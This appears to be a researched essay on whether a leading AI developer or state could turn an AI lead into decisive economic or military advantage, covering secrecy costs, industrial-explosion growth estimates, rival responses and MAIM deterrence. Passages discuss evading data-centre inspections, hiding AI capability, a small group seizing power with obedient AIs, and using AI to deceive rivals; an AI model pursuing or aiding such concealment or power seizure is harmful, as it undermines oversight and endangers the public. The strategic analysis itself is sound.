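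Davidson points out that the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so most factories and workers are elsewhere. He expects American AI to give workers in, for example, German factories instructions for building new and better robots. A government could ban AI companies from selling abroad, but he thinks this would massively reduce their revenues and might lose them customers to Chinese competitors. A leader that wants to hide how good its AI is faces much the same loss, because if it sold to a German factory, the manager would soon notice that the instructions were extraordinarily good.

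Davidson illustrates a sudden end to all trade with a threefold fall in output. If output then grows at its old rate, the result is a fixed delay rather than a speed tax of three. The leader loses the time it takes output to triple, which is about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if the doubling time is one year. A leader that needs two doublings would take 1.8 times as long as in the open, while one that needs ten would take 1.16 times as long. Losing trade therefore matters most when the leader has little time to convert its lead.

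A leader can keep importing steel and ordinary machine tools under a civilian pretext without giving up secrecy, so the real loss should be smaller than if it ended all trade. Davidson also thinks a country could separate its economy from others gradually, so that output grows more slowly but never falls.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that a secure American project would take years to replace its foreign suppliers. A leader that expects to stay ahead for only one or two years does not have time to wait for a fully domestic supply chain. It has to keep the foreign suppliers and accept that they may learn something about the project.

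Withholding AI from outsiders also has an advantage that the speed tax doesn't include. Davidson notes that rivals can train their own models on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to, and that OpenAI's announcement of o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Hiding the AI system, unlike hiding factories, may therefore slow rivals' research considerably. A leader that does this could convert its lead more slowly but have more time to do so.

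### Divided and duplicated work

Secret projects often divide their staff into groups that are not allowed to talk to each other, as the Manhattan Project did. Two groups may then solve the same problem without knowing it, and a mistake that an outsider would have spotted can go unnoticed for months.

As a rough illustration, suppose coordination between groups takes 20% of an open project's time, and secrecy makes coordination take three times as long. The project then takes 1.4 times as long. If a quarter of all the work also duplicates something another group has done, the project needs a third more work and takes about 1.9 times as long in total. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for an AI project, and they would vary greatly with how strictly the managers divided the work.

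A leader that works in secret can still read what others publish, so most of its slowdown would come from limits on sharing information between its own teams. One reader of *AI 2040* argues that the vast majority of technical progress in the last 200 years came from people giving their discoveries away, and that restrictions on sharing would drastically slow AI research. This is probably true if the whole field stops publishing.

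### Would AI workers keep secrets better?

Secrecy may slow an AI programme less as AI does more of the work. A project that once needed thousands of engineers might need only a few dozen people to direct AI systems, so fewer people could leak information by talking to neighbours or taking jobs with competitors. Davidson describes how a small group could use obedient AIs to automate a government and much of an economy, which would give the group unprecedented control.

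Replacing human staff with AI could make leaks much less likely. Take a project of 10,000 worker-years that has a 50% chance of a leak by one of its staff. If AI reduces the human work to 100 worker-years and each worker-year is as risky as before, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.7%. The project should also duplicate less work. Many copies of one AI system can share everything they know without telling another human, so there would be less need for separate teams that repeat each other's work.

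But AI workers need computing power, which a hidden project may lack. Under Plan A, monitors would check how people use the AIs in legal data centres, so a covert project would find it very hard to use those AIs for its research and would have to run its AI workers on its own small stock of chips. Without inspections, this problem mostly disappears, and AI research becomes even easier to hide than it is now.

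The industrial route benefits less from automation, at least at first. Until there are plenty of capable robots, human crews have to pour the concrete and install the machines. Automation also doesn't shrink a factory or reduce the power it uses. Once robots take over construction, fewer people will witness the work, but satellites will still be able to photograph just as many buildings.

AI may also create new ways for secrets to get out. A spy who used to need contacts in several departments might learn everything from one AI system's records. AI Futures Project hopes AI will speed up the development of lie detectors and of data-centre audits that don't expose private data. Both would make covert projects easier to find. The objection is therefore strong for research, where people are the main source of leaks, and much weaker for anything that needs a large building.

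### The likely tax on each route

The estimates below combine these causes. The industry figures are guesses based on the factor of 1.9 for divided work, with some allowance for lost access to foreign factories.

| Route | Likely speed tax | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Close to 1 in known data centres that nobody inspects; about 6 to 22 on hidden chips under a deal like Plan A | Fair to weak. The second figure extends one team's model, and nobody has tested it. |
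| Finance | Close to 1 for small trades, or for a company that sells older models for a year or so; very high for a product that needs millions of customers | Weak. The revenue figures are real, but they do not measure a slowdown. |
| Industry | About 1 to 1.5 with a believable civilian purpose; perhaps 2 to 4 if the sites have to stay hidden, plus a year or more if the leader has to replace foreign suppliers | Very weak. The numbers rest on illustrative arithmetic. |
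| Weapons | Close to 1 for cyberweapons; about the same as industry for drones and missiles, with further delays if the leader has to avoid visible tests | Weak for AI-designed weapons. Earlier weapons programmes offer a partial comparison. |

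## How fast could an open build-out go?

A leader that builds openly doesn't have to slow down to avoid detection, so its pace depends on how quickly its economy can double. Several forecasters put the doubling time at about a year once robots can do all the physical work. But nobody has built such an economy yet, and a leader would start with excellent AI and hardly any robots. Building the first few million robots could use up much of its lead.

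### Human workers directed by AI

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect production to speed up before robots are ready. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and tell each one how to do the job better. AI could also reorganise whole factories.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this might raise physical output about tenfold. Their figure is the product of three guesses. Workers might become about twice as productive, as the best ones already are. Firms might become about three times as productive if they were all run as well as the top firms. The number of manual workers might double as AI takes over office jobs. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten. They give no date, saying only that the change could happen "quite quickly", depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

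A tenfold increase in output is probably too high an estimate. The guesses behind it overlap, because well-run firms do better partly by hiring better workers and buying better machines. Twice as many workers on the same assembly line don't make twice as many cars, and ten times the output would need roughly ten times the steel and electricity. A doubling or tripling seems more plausible, and even that would give the leader a useful start without waiting for robots.

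### Two quick estimates for robots

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, with machinery no better than today's.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If they had produced nothing but new buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

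The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night, at the pace of a very good worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. However, this price assumes that the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over many years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the factory cost of each robot might rise tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

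They trust the factory method more, though neither method is precise. They say in one place that doubling would take around a year, and in another "a few years".

### Binder's calculation

Binder takes more account of how industries depend on each other. A robot factory needs motors, a motor factory needs copper, and both need buildings and electricity. If one of these grows slowly, it holds back the rest.

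Binder uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945, Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies it to an economy with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

1. For each of 402 American industries, find how much it buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of output. Binder uses the tables for 2017, the latest available.
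2. Find the equipment and buildings each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must now produce along with everything else.
4. Put all the output that remains after materials and repairs into new capacity, leaving nothing for people to consume.
5. Find the mix of industries that can all grow together at the same rate, and calculate that rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

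Suppose there is only one product, and producing $1 of it a year uses 50 cents of materials and needs 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines, a tenth of which wear out each year. After 50 cents for materials and 6 cents for repairs, 44 cents are left for new capacity, which costs 60 cents per dollar of yearly output. Capacity can therefore grow by 44/60, or 73% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in about eleven months.

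With many products, the 50 cents of materials becomes a table A, the 6 cents of repairs a table D, and the 60 cents of capital a table B. The growth rate is the g for which some nonnegative mix of outputs x satisfies x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction time. Data for other advanced economies give similar results. Growth is much slower today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be useless without workers to staff them, a limit that disappears once an economy can manufacture its workers.

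Growth would hardly slow even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because robots make up a small part of total output. Consumption matters more. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would take 20 months to double. Oil would run short after the economy had grown several times over. An economy that chose not to burn fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs.

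A yearly doubling is therefore a maximum for 2017 technology. A real leader would have to feed its population and keep its voters or generals content. But Binder assumes no new inventions and keeps production methods designed around human workers, so he thinks the true maximum is probably higher.

He also considers tasks that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. This is convincing for tasks that people can learn quickly, but a shortage of workers could appear much sooner if the remaining tasks need years of training.

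Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. They estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and that number at first doubled yearly, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. But the first three would still take three years, so a leader with a short lead would gain little from the acceleration.

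They think very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. Their evidence is that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but not when engineers could build a machine that does.

### From few robots to many

The leader has to build most of this automated economy before it can double. Binder models the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors and a planner who weighs consumption now against faster growth later. Total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Today's factories mostly make goods for consumers, and the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce.

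*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a scenario with a much quicker transition. In one of its two endings, the United States keeps racing China, and a fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts using a superintelligent AI called Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Senior politicians and military leaders get access in December, and the public in mid-2028.

Both countries then set up special economic zones, where AI plans the construction and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs come to build the factories, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

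OpenBrain thus hides its best AI for more than half a year while the factories go up in public view. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the scenario that a gap between what the company has and what the public knows opens well before this. The company cites its AI's growing ability to do AI research as a reason to keep quiet.

Making a million robots a month would take a feasible number of factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, so sixteen plants of that size could make a million cars a month, and most robots would be much smaller than cars. It is harder to believe that production could reach that rate quickly, because manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total when Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025.

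Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that converting existing factories would go about five times faster than in the Second World War, though they say they are very uncertain. In the scenario, a fully independent robot economy doubles in about a year. Trade shortens this time, because a young robot economy can buy or take apart what the human economy has already made.

They support the yearly doubling by comparing the weight of the Shanghai plant with the weight of the cars it makes. Using the Empire State Building's weight per square foot as a guide, they estimate that the plant weighs well under a million tons, while it makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. However, the comparison leaves out the weight of the other factories that supply the plant's steel, glass and many of its parts. Cars also can't build the next plant. Binder's calculation avoids both problems.

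*AI 2027* uses its authors' single most likely year for AGI rather than their medians, which were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. They also thought that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. One of their nearer forecasts looks about right. In the story, OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, and Anthropic would slightly exceed that if its sales stayed at their May 2026 level for the rest of the year. But strong AI sales are little evidence of how fast anyone can build robot factories.

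### Construction, permits and power

Large plants currently take years to build. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cites build times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres.

A simple model shows how much such delays matter. Suppose capacity would double every year if construction were instant, but each new plant takes L years to finish. The plants that open today are then the result of investment made L years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g satisfies g × e^(gL) = ln 2, which gives these doubling times:

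| Time to finish a plant | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 years | 2.7 years |
| 6.5 years | 3.6 years |

Even if every plant took as long to build as the slowest chip plants, capacity would double in under four years. Slow construction alone would not prevent an industrial explosion, but it could easily double or triple the time a leader needs. If the investor has already committed the money, waiting for a permit or a grid connection has the same effect as slow construction.

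Binder argues that regulation can delay an industrial explosion but is unlikely to stop it. If one American state bans the robots, builders can move to another, and countries that allow them will become much richer than those that don't. To the objection that new technology spreads slowly, he replies that a few years of slow adoption are minor compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

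That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. But those few years could be as long as a leader's entire lead. Sytsma notes that smartphones, which didn't require their users to build new factories, took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, more like skilled people arriving in an economy than like cars or trains. He points out that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That is better evidence of how fast AI could spread in office work than in construction.

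Special economic zones could remove many of the permits, as they do in AI 2027, though they would not immediately produce more transformers or power plants. But electricity probably wouldn't limit the first few doublings. Suppose a build-out uses 1% of a country's electricity and its use doubles every year. After three years it needs 8% of today's supply, which it could get by outbidding other customers. If the grid grows by only 3% a year, the build-out would need the entire supply in just under seven years. If the grid grows as Binder predicts, the build-out would use about 16% of it after six years.

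Most economists don't expect AGI to make growth much faster, as Davidson's essay for Forethought acknowledges. Binder replies that economists have mostly avoided the question. He cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years, which essentially assumed that AI would stay as it was in 2023. Binder's criticism of that estimate is fair, but it doesn't show that robots will soon be able to run a steelworks.

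### Catching up with the rest of the world

Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output. The rest of the world produces three times as much, and its output grows by 3% a year. If the country's output doubles every T years, it matches the rest of the world's combined output after ln 3 / (ln 2/T − ln 1.03) years.

The first column of results in the table assumes that the country's whole economy grows at the new rate. The other columns start with a fast-growing sector that makes up only 10% or 1% of the country's output, and show when that sector alone matches the rest of the world.

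| Doubling time | Whole economy | Sector starts at 10% | Sector starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 years | 5.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 10.7 years | 18.0 years |
| 4 years | 7.6 years | 23.7 years | 39.7 years |

Starting from 1% of the country's economy adds nearly seven doublings, so a country with a sector that doubles every year could still need most of a decade to match everyone else. Counting the other 99% of its economy, growing by 3% a year, would reduce the time from 8.6 years to 8.0. If instead the sector's growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the 8.6 years would fall to about 5.1.

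Converting existing factories could speed up the build-out more than making new ones double faster. If the fast-growing sector doubled every year, a country that moved a tenth of its economy into it at the start would save three and a half years.

These figures assume that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% and never copies anything.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output don't change. Davidson argues that the shares could change once countries can turn output directly into more AI and robot workers, because larger economies would then grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace of growth.

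Suppose two groups of countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, don't trade with each other, and have the same k of 1/600 a year. After five years their outputs are 120 and 60, and after nine years they are 600 and 100. The larger group's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 86%, although both groups follow the same rule.

A single country would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away, because other countries could join together. That is about twice the current American share. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

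Davidson's main doubt is whether a leader could keep rivals from copying its technology. Japan and China both caught up quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology developed elsewhere, and a leader could hardly stop rivals from buying one of its robots and taking it apart. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would resist that effort because they would lose foreign sales. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to attempt it, acting together to outgrow authoritarian countries, although a small group that had seized power could also try.

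Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter. Engineers who take apart a foreign robot work at human speed, so if the leader's technology improves 100 times faster than usual, their copy will be obsolete before they finish it. He believes even a small state could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in AI and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months might be.

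Davidson objects that the copiers would have AI too, since they could build their own or buy it from the leader's companies if those companies would sell. He accepts that AI six months behind might be far too weak during a very rapid burst of software progress. But he argues that rivals would get equally good AI once the burst ended, and could still catch up if the industrial explosion had years left. He also thinks that existing companies would demand a large share of the gains. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for one from a rival. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent AI to find a way around ASML, perhaps by buying the company or hiring away its suppliers.

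Much of the disagreement is about how fast factories and robots can multiply during the lead. A state with 0.5% of world output needs about 7.6 doublings to match the rest of the world combined. It would have to double its capacity every 24 days to do this within six months. At one doubling a year, it would need about eight years. Kokotajlo gives a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic machines in under three months. Unless something like that happens, a small state with a six-month lead can't get far enough ahead.

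A single company would have a similar problem. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months left before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month to catch up in time. He thinks this is unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

Sytsma models when an early AI lead lasts. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which provides data that improves the AI. Copying reduces the technology lead, and market saturation reduces the lead in use. If hardware is plentiful and the AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, the lead grows only when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of decline. In Sytsma's example of a world where AI progress stalls, the feedback product is 0.005 and the decline product is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In the example with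 strong feedback, the products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows even though rivals copy quickly.

Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. In 39% to 62% of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investors moved their money. These percentages depend largely on the range Sytsma chose for one value, which measures how strongly an AI lead feeds on itself, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew that value evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws were likely to be positive, and 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from those draws.

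In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years when AI progress reinforces itself and 14.5 years when it doesn't. In a few simulations, the gap took only three years to develop. Both medians are longer than most people expect an AI lead to last, but in the model, income from an early lead can pay for hardware that keeps the leader ahead after rivals have begun to catch up.

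### Weapons

A leader might not need to outproduce the world if it could build a decisive weapon sooner. AI could greatly shorten the design work, but it can't shorten testing and production as much.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* examines whether a country with better AI could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could retaliate. Pimpale expects AI to automate most of the software and, later, much of the electrical and mechanical design. After that, the need for experiments would limit the pace. If a missile programme normally takes three years of design and two years of tests, making the design work ten times faster would shorten the programme from five years to 2.3, but it would still take two years even if the design took no time at all.

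The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each one a 55% chance of success. To stop any missiles that survived the first strike, the attacker in this scenario would need thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. If production doubled every year, a country would have to make more than 3,200 orbital interceptors in the first year to have 100,000 after five. Pimpale estimates that the whole effort would take two to five years once a country had a sufficient AI lead.

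In AI 2027, Agent-5 promises that weapons able to withstand anything China builds will be ready within a few months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's ideas include a few thousand underwater drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines, and small attack drones that spies could smuggle close to their targets. They also suggest using Agent-5 to analyse intelligence and command forces, which would need no new factories.

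A few months is believable for the software, and perhaps for small drones that existing factories could make. It is much too short for the underwater drones, because engineers would have to test them at sea many times to learn whether they could find and follow a quiet submarine. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. In that time, the United States might improve its military software and build many drones, but it could not put 100,000 interceptors into orbit.

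## How quickly could rivals notice and respond?

A leader whose build-out takes several years needs its rivals to take at least that long to match or stop it. Their speed depends heavily on the kind of response. In June 2026 the American government restricted an AI model three days after its release, but after exposing an Iranian nuclear plant, it waited almost sixteen years to bomb the site.

### Five stages of a reaction

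Five things have to happen during a rival's reaction time.

1. *Noticing*: an analyst sees that something unusual is going on. A satellite photograph can sit in an archive for months before anyone looks at it closely.
2. *Judging*: the rival works out what the activity is for and how dangerous it is.
3. *Deciding*: the rival's leaders choose a response and accept its risks.
4. *Acting*: they carry it out, for example by training a model, issuing a ban or sending bombers.
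5. *Taking effect*: the response begins to slow the leader or strengthen the rival.

Suppose these steps take one, three, six, one and one months, for a total of a year. Halving the action time would shorten the rival's response by two weeks, while halving the decision time would shorten it by three months.

A rival can also do some of the work early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that even when little is at stake, intelligence agencies spy on foreign AI projects and military hackers prepare attacks on foreign data centres. Imitators can skip the judging stage. A company copies a competitor's product because customers want it, whether or not it suspects a bid for dominance.

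### Imitation

The best measurements of imitation compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its overview page, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about three months in October 2025, so open models do not seem to have been catching up in general ability.

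The gap is larger for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats this gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

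Public tests may also make imitators look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a gap measured at four months would really be nearly eight. However, some private testers may run open models through outside companies that serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

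These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Google and OpenAI, both American, have published open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. Epoch AI compared the best models from each country, open or closed, and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The two gaps overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. One of them, Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026 and scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had five months earlier.

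All of these comparisons measure the time between public releases. They are good evidence of how soon a rival can match a publicly available model, but if a leader hides its best model, rivals will start responding later. A four-month gap would also matter more during a burst of rapid software progress.

The longest stage in copying a model is acting, since the imitator has to develop and train its own. But it can usually do this with chips and buildings it already has. To copy an industrial base, it has to build factories and the factories that supply them, many of which take years to complete.

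A simple model shows how the two kinds of copying combine. Suppose two countries start with equal industry, and the second gets equally good AI d years after the first. If industry doubles every T years in each country once it has the AI, the leader's industry will stay 2^(d/T) times as large as the follower's. With a doubling time of one year, the leader's industry will be 1.26 times as large after a four-month delay and 1.5 times as large after a seven-month delay. If the follower also takes two years longer to build its first robot factories, because it lacks machine tools or suppliers, the ratio in the seven-month case rises to about six. The follower's delay in building factories could therefore matter far more than its delay in getting the AI.

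### Theft

A rival could steal the model instead of training its own. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can transfer in 22 hours. Getting into the developer's network is slower and could take months or years, unless the rival already has access. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", so a capable state may well have that access already.

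The guest article on observability in AI Frontiers adds that spying to follow a rival's progress is hard to separate from spying to steal its secrets. A rival could therefore discover the lead and steal the model in the same operation. It would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and the stolen copy would soon be out of date if the leader kept improving its AI quickly.

### Bans and embargoes

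The quickest response to a company's AI lead may come from its own government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, as Chow reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Both were the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to fewer customers.

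That Friday, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

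The government could move this fast because it had power over the company and believed existing law already allowed the order. It cited a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. National Law Review calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government also reached its judgment very quickly. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic did not think this justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary exempted certain trusted partners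 from the restriction on Mythos 5 but kept the one on Fable 5.

This case shows that a government can decide on an action and put it into effect within a few days when the target is a domestic company. But it was a response to a reported safety flaw rather than a lead, so it doesn't show how soon a government would recognise a bid for dominance.

A foreign government can't shut down the leader's model by sending a letter, but it can refuse to sell the leader chips, machinery or materials. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The leader would still have the chips it had already bought. If its stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, a complete embargo would leave it with half as many chips at the end of that year as it would have had. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how research depends on computing power,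 that would slow its research by a factor of about 1.7.

For chips, then, the longest stage is waiting for the response to take effect. An embargo on machine tools or motors could hurt a build-out sooner, because a leader that doubles its capacity every year needs as much new machinery each year as it already owns. The leader would still have its stockpiles, and smugglers could bring in more.

### Two nuclear sites

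Governments have had to decide many times whether to destroy a rival's weapons project. In two cases with fairly clear dates, the attackers' intelligence services had recognised the site well before the bombing.

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. American analysts had found the building in satellite pictures by 2006 but didn't know what it was for. In early 2007, Israeli agents obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor suited to making plutonium. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush declined in July, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on the night of 5–6 September.

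Fordow is an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Western intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years before the American, French and British leaders exposed it on 25 September 2009. Iran was enriching uranium there by January 2012. It stopped under a July 2015 deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at the plant the following year. American bombers struck Fordow on 22 June 2025.

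| Stage | Syria's reactor | Iran's Fordow plant |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | By 2006 | Several years before 2009 |
| Judging | Finished in early 2007, after Israel obtained the photographs | Finished by September 2009 |
| Deciding | About six months | Almost sixteen years, including the period of the deal |
| Acting | One night in September 2007 | One night in June 2025 |
| Taking effect | At once | At once, though early American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years |

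The attackers acted within hours once they had decided. The cases differed in how long the attackers took to decide, which depended on what they expected to happen if they waited. Israel thought the Syrian reactor would soon start up, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material. The United States faced no comparable deadline at Fordow. It tried sanctions and negotiation first, and it needed very heavy bombs to reach the plant. It attacked only after more than a week of Israeli bombing had badly damaged Iran's air defences.

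Even if an AI leader knows when its rivals noticed the build-out, it therefore can't predict when they will attack. They might wait years and then strike within days of an event that changes the odds. They might also be much more cautious than Israel and the United States were in these cases, because Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and an AI leader probably would have them.

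Fordow is also a rough guide to how long a negotiated response could take. The 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, more than six years after the plant was exposed. Reaching agreement took most of that time, and inspectors then had to confirm that Iran had carried out the terms. Two governments that both feared superintelligence might reach a deal faster, but they would have to invent many of the inspection methods.

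### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence in which rivals notice and respond in time. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

1. A state that alone controls superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
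2. Its rivals understand this and can't rely on promises that it will behave well.
3. They can spy on its AI projects and sabotage them fairly easily.
4. They will therefore disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance.
5. Each state knows this, so it holds back from making such a bid.

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM rivals act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja note that sabotage can therefore deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible.

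In the proposed sequence of responses, rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. A leader can protect its data centres by building them underground, but *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that this takes three to five times longer. Defending against attack would therefore slow down even a leader that isn't trying to hide.

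A response can work only if the rivals finish all five stages before the leader's AI becomes too powerful to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, earlier proposed enforcing a halt to AI development by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the same assumption behind that proposal, which is that outsiders can detect some level of progress at which stepping in would still prevent AI smarter than humans.

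### Can rivals see a bid in time?

The article in AI Frontiers gives reasons to doubt that rivals could notice and respond in time. AI may advance in sudden bursts, and the inspection technology that MAIM's supporters hope for might not exist until after the critical advance. A leader could also spread false information to make its AI look less capable than it is, perhaps with the AI's help.

A rival that knows it might miss the decisive moment could become more dangerous, because it may lose everything if it waits for better evidence. That gives it a reason to attack on weak evidence, and the leader, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. Poor visibility can therefore lengthen the time a rival spends judging the evidence in some crises and nearly eliminate it in others.

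Hendrycks and Khoja expect the critical period to be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does all the work of developing better AI. They say that most projections have this taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals enough time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks it could take only days or weeks. A rival that reacts as fast as Israel did after it obtained the photographs from Syria would have six months to spare if the recursion takes a year, but if it takes three weeks, only sabotage prepared in advance could work.

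A recursion is also harder to detect than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge in their answer. It would happen in data centres that already exist, and the share of research done by AI might rise gradually from half to nearly all. A spy inside the company might be able to tell when the process had become a recursion, but a satellite analyst couldn't.

### Thresholds and targets

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he made earlier with two colleagues at RAND, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack and that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other country, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other for ambiguous signs of danger, which could create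 a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Others share the worry about thresholds. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable. Delaney doubts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that superintelligence has a discrete threshold, and thinks the size of the gap between rivals is what matters. If so, a rival's leaders have to decide how far behind is too far, and they could debate that for years.

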